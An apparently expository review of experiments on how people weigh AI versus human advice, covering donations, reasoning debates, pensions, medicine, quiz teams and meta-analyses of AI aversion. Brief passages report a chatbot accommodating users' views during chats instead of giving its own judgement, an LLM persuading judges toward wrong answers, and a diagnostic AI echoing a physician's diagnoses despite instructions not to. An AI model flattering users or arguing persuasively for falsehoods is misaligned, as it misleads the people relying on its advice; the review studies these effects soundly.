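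The chatbot and the human advisors recommended donating almost the same amount. When they suggested a figure, the chatbot's averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. People could therefore have given the chatbot's advice far more weight and still donated about the same amount. The similarity seems to have come from the conversation itself. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated users' views during the chats. The result is good evidence that this chatbot didn't make people more or less generous than a human advisor did, but weak evidence about how much it would have influenced people if it had disagreed with them.

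In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, either GPT-5 or another participant acted as the advisor and had to argue for an assigned answer. The participants receiving the advice, called judges, were told only that it came from "an advisor". Judges ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including questions on which they had agreed with the advisor from the start. Among judges who disagreed with their advisor on the first question, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human.

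The LLM wasn't labeled as an AI, but 94% of the people who talked to it later said that their advisor was one. But the experiment doesn't show that people followed its advice because it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it probably knew more about the questions. The human advisors had to argue against their own original answer about half the time, and they were ordinary participants rather than experts such as physics teachers, who would have been harder for the LLM to outperform.

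The LLM was also persuasive when it was wrong. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed with the judge, the LLM won 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one. Human advisors won 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. The LLM's success seems to have depended less on being right than the human advisors' did, although the difference between the two gaps (15 and 32 percentage points) was not statistically significant.

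Two differences between the studies help reconcile the results on donations and reasoning questions. Greater trust in an advisor can change a decision only if the advisor recommends something the person wasn't already going to do, and the chatbot mostly agreed with people in the donation study but often opposed them in the reasoning study. The reasoning questions also had right answers, so participants had a reason to defer to an advisor who seemed to know more. The donation decision had no right answer because it depended on how much each person wanted to keep £97.

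### How far people move toward a chatbot's recommendation

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how AI advice influenced a complicated decision. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance between eleven investment products, and paid a bonus that depended on simulated returns. Everyone then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choices. Half received an aggressive portfolio from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and half received a conservative one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants knew that an AI had produced the recommendation but not which model.

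Chance decided who received which recommendation, and both groups had a second look at their portfolios, so any systematic difference between the groups' final portfolios must come from the advice. The aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the conservative one did. After adjusting for first choices, the groups' final holdings of these products differed by about 14 points, which is 34% of the difference in the advice. Across the whole portfolio, the figure was 37%, which the researchers call the pass-through.

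Choi and colleagues also calculated a weight of advice for each person. Because a portfolio of eleven products is not a single number, they measured how far each person moved along the line from their first portfolio to the recommended one. The average weight was 0.51 among the 81% who revised their portfolios, and 0.41 across everyone, with those who changed nothing counted as 0.

Some people who resisted the advice were wrong about its quality. After the task, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. People with that mistaken belief moved about 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, while others moved 26%. Because the researchers asked about this belief after the decision, some people may have adopted it to justify ignoring the advice.

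Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph about diversification that explained the recommendation. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanation was sensible and gave people little to object to, but it may not have given them much information either. Bad explanations may matter more. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice if the AI justified it badly.

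Receiving the aggressive recommendation raised the expected annual return of people's portfolios by 1.2 percentage points and their volatility by 2.1 points, with no detectable improvement in the return for the risk taken. Changes of this size would be significant for a real pension. Both models had worked from identical information, so a saver's exposure to risk could depend partly on which chatbot they asked. It could also depend on when they asked, because each model's answers varied. The recommendations in the experiment were only the most common answers in 100 attempts, given 32 times by GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times by GPT-4o.

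### Following personal advice in everyday life

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults, recruited to represent the UK population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

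In the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies too, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, which makes the main figure less striking. Many people may report following a chatbot's advice because the suggestions are easy, because they had already planned to do something similar, or because they think the researchers want to hear it. Someone who tried only one of several suggestions could presumably also answer yes.

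Personalizing the advice had a small effect. When the chatbot had access to participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The effect of personalization could be larger for a commercial chatbot that stores months of conversations, because it may have far more information about a user.

Participants were not clearly more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% reported following advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes. They weren't necessarily careless, since people with serious problems may have more reason to act. A filter also blocked potentially harmful messages. Without it, about 1% of participants would have received at least one.

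The advice had no measurable lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who had not, but this was equally true of people who had followed advice about hobbies.

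### Comparison with human advisors

It is tempting to compare these percentages with the weights that people give human advice. The next table shows why this can be misleading.

| Study | Advisor | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Mostly people | Average share of the distance that judges moved toward the advice | 39% |
| Choi and colleagues | AI | Average share of the distance that savers moved toward the recommended portfolio | 41% |
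| Choi and colleagues | AI | Share of the difference between two recommendations that appeared in final portfolios | 37% |
| Jones and colleagues | Another participant | Share of first-question disagreements that ended with the advisor's answer | 50% |
| Jones and colleagues | LLM | Share of first-question disagreements that ended with the advisor's answer | 83% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | LLM | Share of people who said they had followed the advice | 76% |

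Only the first two rows measure nearly the same thing, and their values are almost equal, which suggests that people treat an AI's pension advice much as they treat advice in general. But a pension portfolio has no single correct answer, and 41% is somewhat low compared with the pooled studies, where people moved 55% of the way toward advice on subjective or uncertain quantities when they knew nothing special about the advisor. The pension experiment had no human advisor, so it can't show whether the same people would have moved further toward a financial planner's recommendation.

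A person can move 40% of the way toward a recommendation and still say that they followed it, so the 76% is not evidence that people give chatbots twice the usual weight. In the table, only the study by Jones and colleagues directly compares an AI with a human, and the human was a layperson.

### When people receive both human and AI advice

Tutella (2026) reports a study led by Penn State researchers in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*. In the study, 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

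When the assistant agreed, people found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. Disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

It is reasonable to become less certain when two advisors disagree, but harder to justify thinking the doctor is lazy, since seeking a second opinion is extra work. The study did not include a second opinion from a human, at least in Tutella's account, so the effects may come from disagreement in general rather than from AI. It also measured what people thought of the doctor, not whose advice they would have followed.

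A doctor may lose some credibility just by using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose description either mentioned using AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, or didn't mention AI. They rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic whenever the description mentioned AI. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis, and to 3.32 when the doctor used it only for administration. The last result suggests a general dislike of AI in medicine, since using AI for administration shouldn't make a diagnosis worse.

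When Reis and colleagues labelled medical answers as the joint work of an AI and a doctor, people rated them as no more reliable than answers from an AI alone, and less reliable than answers from a doctor alone.

Experiments outside medicine have found the reverse. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues gave people identical advice labelled as coming from a human, an algorithm or both. People gave the algorithm's advice and the combined advice more weight than the human's, but gave the combined advice no more weight than the algorithm's. Darrah and colleagues had expected algorithm aversion, because participants had seen feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect.

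In both cases, people treated combined human and AI advice much like advice from the AI or algorithm alone. They valued it less than advice from a doctor, but more than advice from someone described only as a human. Adding a human to an AI system may therefore do little to change how people receive its advice, even if it makes the advice better.

In one part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants saw recommendations from both the city's AI system and a personal AI assistant. The fitted weights were 0.37 for the city's system, 0.28 for the assistant and 0.35 for the participant's own forecast. The two AIs' combined weight of 0.65 was the same as the city's system received when it was the only advisor. This resembles the finding that people give a group of human advisors about the same total weight regardless of the group's size. However, the rounds used different tasks in a fixed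 order, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

None of these experiments gave people conflicting advice from a real expert and a real chatbot and recorded which advice they followed. That is the most important comparison for a patient whose doctor and chatbot recommend different treatments.

### Ratings, actions and newer models

The AI label in the medical experiment lowered ratings without affecting how many people saved the link, and the chatbot in the donation experiment received far higher ratings without changing donations. Ratings are easy to give and may reflect anything people like about an advisor, including politeness, effort and agreement. Acting on advice takes time or money, and also depends on what the person already wanted.

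Asking people specifically whether they intend to follow advice may predict their behaviour better than asking whether the advice is good. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, people who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so weeks later. After adjusting for this intention, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not predict what people reported doing, though those qualities might have affected behaviour by shaping the intention.

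Results about particular models also go out of date quickly. The GPT-3 answers in the overtrust study were already old when the journal published the study in 2025. Choi and colleagues collected their data in spring 2024 but did not release their paper until August 2026. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 in their last experiment because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.

People may not like each new model better than the last. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked LLM advice on well-being above the most popular advice on Reddit, but they rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

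Some of these findings will probably become outdated sooner than others. The share of inaccurate answers depends directly on the model. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, people who trust it as much as before will be led into fewer errors, but people who are as reluctant as before will reject more good advice. The effect of an AI label depends on what the public believes about AI, which may change more slowly than the technology. The tendency to move only part of the way toward a recommendation is likely to last longest, since psychologists found it with human advisors decades before the public could get advice from chatbots.

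## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

A doctor can check an opinion about a patient against test results and past cases, which most patients can't do. Doctors and other professionals might therefore care less than the public about whether an opinion comes from an AI system or a colleague. But they may also be overconfident in their own judgement, which could explain why the national security professionals gave little weight to any advice.

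### The same advice from an AI or a colleague

In a randomised study, doctors who teach internal medicine at medical schools rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, according to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist.

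In experiments by Reis and colleagues, members of the public judged medical answers more harshly when they were labeled as AI. Doctors may differ because they can evaluate the content and so depend less on the label. But equal adoption rates don't necessarily mean that doctors use advice well, since they could be ignoring half of an excellent consultation under either label.

Physicians in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* were also about equally satisfied with LLM answers whether or not they knew the source. They first put 25 medical dilemmas to three LLMs and rated the 75 answers. They then rated 75 LLM answers to another 25 dilemmas without knowing what had written them. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. But questioning the LLMs themselves in the first stage could have made the answers more useful to the physicians and hidden some dislike of AI.

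In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians rated advice without knowing its source. On average, they preferred the AI's advice to the expert's, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

An older experiment suggests that specialists judge AI advice about their own subject more harshly than other doctors do. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes how researchers showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to radiologists and to internal and emergency medicine physicians, who have less expertise in reading them. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, while the other physicians did not. But inaccurate advice led to worse diagnoses whichever label it had, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI did little to protect them from its mistakes.

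### Planted errors

Other researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see whether doctors notice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two of these trials. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the more recent one in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult an LLM's suggestions, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained errors.

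In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity. The case notes given to the physicians contained no such test, so a careful reader could have caught this mistake.

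Physicians who received flawed advice on three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate advice on all six. If the cases counted equally and the flawed advice affected only the scores on those three cases, the difference on them was about 23 percentage points.

Over-reliance may not explain all of that difference. The comparison group had good advice on the same three cases, so a physician who spotted every error and ignored the AI would still have had less help than that group. A group without AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Everyone took the course, so the trial also can't show whether the course made physicians more careful.

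An earlier trial led by Sarah Jabbour (2023) did measure how well clinicians performed alone. In it, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing the clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. This highlighting does not explain how the model reached its conclusion, so the result may not apply to the written explanations that chatbots give.

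Both trials show that wrong advice can mislead professionals. Neither had a group that received the same errors from a human consultant, so they don't show whether an AI's wrong advice misleads professionals more than a colleague's would. In the older X-ray experiment, labeling the wrong advice as human or AI made no clear difference.

Gradual failure in an AI system may be harder to notice than an occasional strange mistake. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in tests. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

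Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants agreed with it in the 42% of cases they got wrong. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI. But half of the participants answered alone before seeing each recommendation, and their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly across the four blocks.

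Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed a change. Those who answered alone first had lost confidence in their own answers faster than participants lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led people to question themselves rather than the system. The last block was unusual because the researchers had also mismatched the sounds and the pictures. In addition, 37.5% of the participants were still students.

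### Diagnosing before or after the AI

Some medical experts recommend that doctors form their own opinion before consulting AI, so that the AI's diagnosis can't anchor their first impression and they have something to compare it with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues customised a version of GPT-4 for joint diagnosis and compared this order with the reverse in a trial of 70 US physicians.

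The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it. The system also summarized where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
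| Physicians who answered, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The first two rows come from the same physicians, before and after they saw the AI's opinion. No group revised its answers without AI, so taking a second look at the case may account for part of the improvement from 75% to 82%. This problem doesn't affect the result for the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first, but they were different people from those who scored 75% without AI.

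The order made no significant difference to the overall score. The 95% interval for the advantage of seeing the AI first ran from −1.7 to 7.6 points, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. On the parts that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026). Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI is more persuasive when physicians see it first. This AI did better than unaided physicians, so more influence should raise scores, but a worse AI with the same influence could lower them.

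The heart sound experiment makes that explanation less certain. If early advice is more persuasive, people who see it first should do worse when the AI is wrong. But in the block where the AI was always wrong, participants who saw its answer first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who gave their own answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and better evidence that it is not a dependable safeguard.

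Letting the doctor answer first can also make the AI's advice less independent. Everett and colleagues compared lists of possible diagnoses in 58 cases. When the AI had seen the physician's list, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answers. When it had not seen the list, the figure was 3%. A physician who sees the AI list the same three diagnoses may take this as confirmation, even though the AI has partly repeated the physician's own opinion.

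Bihorac recommends that hospitals ask sellers of diagnostic tools for a demonstration in which the doctor and the AI each record an impression before either has access to the other's. This keeps the two opinions independent and makes any disagreement visible, but it doesn't settle how the doctor should resolve it.

### Investment experts

Professionals may also weight an AI's advice differently depending on what it recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews on how investment experts use AI advice when evaluating possible investments. Their evaluations changed significantly when the AI advised against investing, but not when it advised investing. The researchers found no such asymmetry when the advice came from a human.

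The experts judged investments partly on explicit knowledge, which people can write down as facts and rules, and partly on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. They thought AI could use explicit knowledge but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge. They could reject a company with bad accounts on explicit knowledge alone, so they could accept an AI's negative assessment. A good investment has to meet both explicit and tacit criteria, so a positive assessment seemed incomplete to them. It made them reconsider the tacit criteria, and they often ended up disagreeing with the AI.

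This is reasonable if the experts are right about what AI can do. If they are wrong, they will err toward rejecting companies. Suppose an expert likes a company that will fail and dislikes one that will succeed, and the AI is right about both. The expert will probably drop the first company but still turn down the second, so AI advice will make the expert more cautious even if the AI is equally good at spotting failures and successes.

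An average weight of advice would hide this pattern. The same experts would appear averse to AI in a study where it mostly recommended investing, but receptive in one where it mostly recommended against it. Medicine may have a similar asymmetry, such as between advice to order another test and advice to send a patient home, but we can't tell from the investment results which advice doctors would weight more heavily.

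### Expert quiz players

Quiz questions have clear right answers, which makes it easier to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues held tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

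The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more often than if the teams had always picked the better of the two AI answers (77.6%). In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. The quiz favoured combining opinions because its writers designed the questions so that people and AIs would struggle with different things.

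Gor and colleagues report that players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and abandoned a correct answer because of wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time. By this count, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, but both were rare, and the difference is little evidence that the players were stubborn.

The measure of over-reliance also leaves out some wrong advice that the players followed. In about half of the decisions, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in one. It then accepted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. Accepting a wrong answer here doesn't count as over-reliance because the team had no right answer to give up. A team with no idea of its own may well be wise to accept an answer that is probably right, but its members could still end up believing something false.

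Teams were most likely to reject correct advice when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In these cases they failed to switch 64.5% of the time, which is understandable because two of the three opinions favoured the wrong answer. A doctor who consults two chatbots could be misled in the same way, particularly if one of them has seen the doctor's diagnosis and repeated it.

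The teams improved with practice. When their AI teammates disagreed, the teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. They could see how the AIs performed from round to round, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

### Whether experts under-rely and novices over-rely

The quiz tournament gives some support to the common claim that experts trust AI too little and novices trust it too much. One strong team relied on AI too little, and a weak one relied on it too much. In another part of the game, teams could stop an AI from answering for them. This gained points for eight of the nine teams, and the exception was a strong team that stopped its AIs too readily.

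Some doctors have also failed to benefit from good AI advice. In an earlier trial with the same cases that Everett and colleagues used, physicians with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those without it, even though GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers suspected that the physicians were not skilled at prompting it, so distrust may not have been the main reason it didn't help.

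*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* gives a clearer example of resistance. Five cardiologists looked for a severely narrowed heart valve on ultrasound scans, with and without AI. Four of them together detected 5.5 percentage points more of the severe cases with AI. The fifth, who had been certified for more than five years, had low accuracy alone and did not improve with AI, and so seems to have ignored advice that could have helped a lot. But this is one person, and the researchers divided the cardiologists this way only after seeing the results.

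Giving advice less weight is not always under-reliance, however. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations after making their own plans. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of everyday primary care cases, but in only 7.5% of cases that called for a specialist. On the specialist cases, their adherence to the recommended practice doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%. The physicians relied more on AI in the cases they knew less about, which is consistent with the formula for the best weight.

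The physicians also had good reasons to reject some of the LLM's suggestions. An LLM can list every possible test and referral, but a physician has limited time and has to ration tests that are unlikely to help. A grader who counts every rejected suggestion as a mistake will therefore overestimate how much physicians under-rely on AI advice.

The trials that planted errors in the AI's advice are harder to reconcile with the claim, because they show that experts can over-rely on AI too. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI did worse when the advice was flawed, and clinicians who saw biased AI predictions did worse than they had alone.

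The conflict comes partly from how researchers design these studies. If the AI is right on every case, the only mistake participants can make with its advice is to reject it. If researchers plant mistakes, they mainly learn how often people accept them. The same doctor could look stubborn in one study and gullible in the other, and researchers can only learn whether the doctor distinguishes right advice from wrong by including both in the same experiment.

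In the quiz tournament, which included both experts and novices, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI, and teams of middling skill struck the best balance. The tournament had only nine teams, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that expertise may affect how much advice people accept more than how well they choose which advice to accept. These studies leave the claim about novices largely untested, because almost none gave laypeople the same advice as experts.

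### Written cases and real patients

Almost all of the medical results come from written cases or recordings. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same facts, already selected and in order. In a clinic, the doctor has to find those facts, and may notice that a patient is in pain or seems confused about their medicines. Having information the AI lacks would justify giving more weight to the doctor's own opinion, so doctors who rely on AI appropriately in an experiment might rely on it too much at work.

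Many of the samples are also small. Everett and colleagues tested 70 physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested 44, and the heart valve study had only five cardiologists. Volunteers may like AI more than colleagues who don't volunteer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 91% of participants were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning before they tried the system. Using unfamiliar software for an hour is also quite different from using AI every day, as some radiologists do.

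Participants in these experiments could not harm a patient or lose a lawsuit, but practicing doctors have legal reasons both to question AI and to agree with it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical regulators. The policy holds physicians responsible for any harm from their use of AI, which gives them a reason to check its advice. But *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor worried about being sued might therefore follow AI advice that they would have rejected in an experiment.

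## What pooled analyses of human-versus-AI studies find

When experiments disagree, researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Because the experiments use different scales, they first convert each result to an effect size. Meta-analyses of AI and human advisors mostly use d, the difference between the two average responses, measured in standard deviations. A positive d means that people favoured the AI over the human, and a negative d means the reverse. At a d of −0.50, a randomly chosen person's response to the human will be more favourable than another randomly chosen person's response to the AI about 64% of the time.

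Combining experiments reduces random error, which is useful when many of them are small. It also lets researchers check whether the results vary with the task, the participants or the year. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the experiments share. For example, if participants mostly imagined their decisions, the average may not apply to real ones. Comparisons between groups of studies are also weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because studies that differ in one way usually differ in others.

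### Capability and personal tailoring

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, argue that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal tailoring. MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. The school's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives skin cancer as a contrasting example, in which patients often prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel that a medical decision should reflect their own circumstances.

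Qin and colleagues tested this idea on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured the AI when it seemed more capable and tailoring seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37), and favoured the human in all other cases (d = −0.50, 95% interval −0.63 to −0.37). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives averages for all four combinations, shown here without eight outliers.

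| | Tailoring seems unnecessary | Tailoring seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The top row supports the claim about tailoring, but −0.43 comes from only 27 effect sizes in 14 samples. Published studies in that group were also more favourable to AI than unpublished ones, by 0.82. In the bottom row, people were slightly less averse to AI when tailoring seemed necessary. Perhaps people who already think an AI is worse than a human would reject it whether or not tailoring seemed necessary.

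Results also vary widely around the averages. Even when the AI seemed more capable and tailoring seemed unnecessary, 80% of new results are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67. A new study that met both conditions could still find a slight preference for humans.

### Whether the account is circular

MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders, not the participants, rated capability and tailoring in each context according to their own perceptions. This avoids relying on participants, who might call an AI capable because they had just decided to follow it. But the coders may have known the results of famous experiments, which could have influenced their ratings.

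More seriously, the coders' opinions of AI and the participants' preferences may both reflect what the public thinks of AI. For the pooled studies that measured attitudes such as trust, the claim about capability is nearly circular, because it amounts to little more than people thinking well of AI on tasks where they think well of AI. It is more informative for studies that measured choices. The claim about tailoring is less circular, because wanting individual treatment is not an opinion about AI.

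Qin and colleagues also had 13 coders rate how emotional each of 93 decision contexts was. Emotion made little difference to preferences once the analysis took capability into account. When the AI seemed more capable, the average d was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones. When it did not, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50.

A better test of capability would randomly vary what people learn about the AI. Castelo and colleagues came close by telling some participants that algorithms can understand emotions. Their result, which doesn't depend on coders' opinions, supports the claim that people's beliefs about an AI's ability affect how much they rely on it.

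### A small and shrinking reluctance

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies, representing 119,358 people. They found an average d of −0.15 (95% interval −0.22 to −0.08), a small preference for humans equivalent to a more favourable response to the human about 54% of the time. After adjusting for features of the AI, the task and the participants, they found that acceptance of AI rose by 0.02 per year. At that rate, the average reluctance would disappear in seven or eight years.

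*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) reports a similar average of −0.21, from 440 effect sizes and 76,142 people. Its analysis file, *Descriptive Statistics*, divides the results by publication date and by type of response, including "judgements", which are people's views on matters such as the AI's competence.

| Publication date | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
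|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onward | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Most of the overall change came after 2020. In the newest studies, people judged AI about as favourably as they judged humans, but they still felt less positive about it and were less inclined to use it. People's opinion of AI's competence may therefore improve faster than their willingness to rely on it.

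These figures compare different experiments, not the same people over time. Only 14 effect sizes come from before 2010, compared with 300 from 2020 onward. If researchers began studying tasks that suit AI better, the average would rise even if nobody changed their mind. It is also hard to attribute the trend to familiarity with technology alone, because Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use.

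The trend is also weak evidence about chatbots. The studies that Zehnle and colleagues pooled run only to 2023, and the 83 articles in Qin and colleagues' analysis date from 2000 to 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so few if any participants in those articles could have used it. Li and colleagues classed 37 of their 287 effect sizes as involving general-purpose AI, the category that includes ChatGPT.

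### Judging advice and acting on it

In *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing*, Jin, Yang and colleagues argue that results conflict because researchers put participants in different positions. Some are bystanders, who only evaluate what a human or an AI has produced, and others are decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The decision-makers' preference was weaker when the matter felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

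In an example from the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human, but are more likely to adopt the human's plan. This may partly restate the tailoring account, since people presumably want tailored advice most on matters that affect them personally. One exception is the study by Reis and colleagues, in which participants read medical answers as bystanders but still gave lower ratings to those with an AI label.

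The association recommends human advisors for high-stakes, emotionally sensitive matters and AI for low-stakes tasks. Following this advice would suit people's preferences, but if an AI gave more accurate health advice than a human, people would miss out on the better advice where mistakes do the most harm.

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pools 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of how 281,954 people responded to robots, chatbots, algorithms or human employees. Customers were often sceptical of the automated agents, but they chose them and bought from them as they would with humans.

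Other results on this question are mixed. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Li and colleagues found similar simple averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17), but after adjustment the result for behaviour was 0.27 lower. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14) than in the others (−0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant.

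The researchers define behaviour differently. Li and colleagues count an intention to use AI as behaviour, while Gelbrich and colleagues group intentions with perceptions and count actions such as purchases separately. Buying from an automated agent also differs from taking its advice. A customer who wants a coffee may buy it whether a person or a robot serves it. Similarly, people in the donation experiment gave about the same amount after talking to advisors they trusted to very different degrees. The comparison by Jin and colleagues is closer to advice taking because it concerns whether people accept a recommendation.

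### Where the differences come from

All of these analyses found some reluctance toward AI, but their findings about its causes conflict. For example, Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when it was a physical robot. Zehnle and colleagues instead found the strongest aversion toward robots (d = −0.83), although that estimate comes from only 13 effect sizes.

The next table shows how much several features of the studies changed the results. A positive number means people responded more favourably to AI under the condition named first.

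| Comparison | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies from 2020 onward, compared with 2015–2019 | 0.30 | 0.02 per year |
| Human comparator is not an expert, compared with an expert | 0.27 | Not tested |
| AI advises or has limited autonomy, compared with acting on its own | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Participants have an incentive, such as pay for accuracy, compared with none | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.36 |
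| Participants see only one source, compared with both | 0.19 | −0.01 (not significant) |

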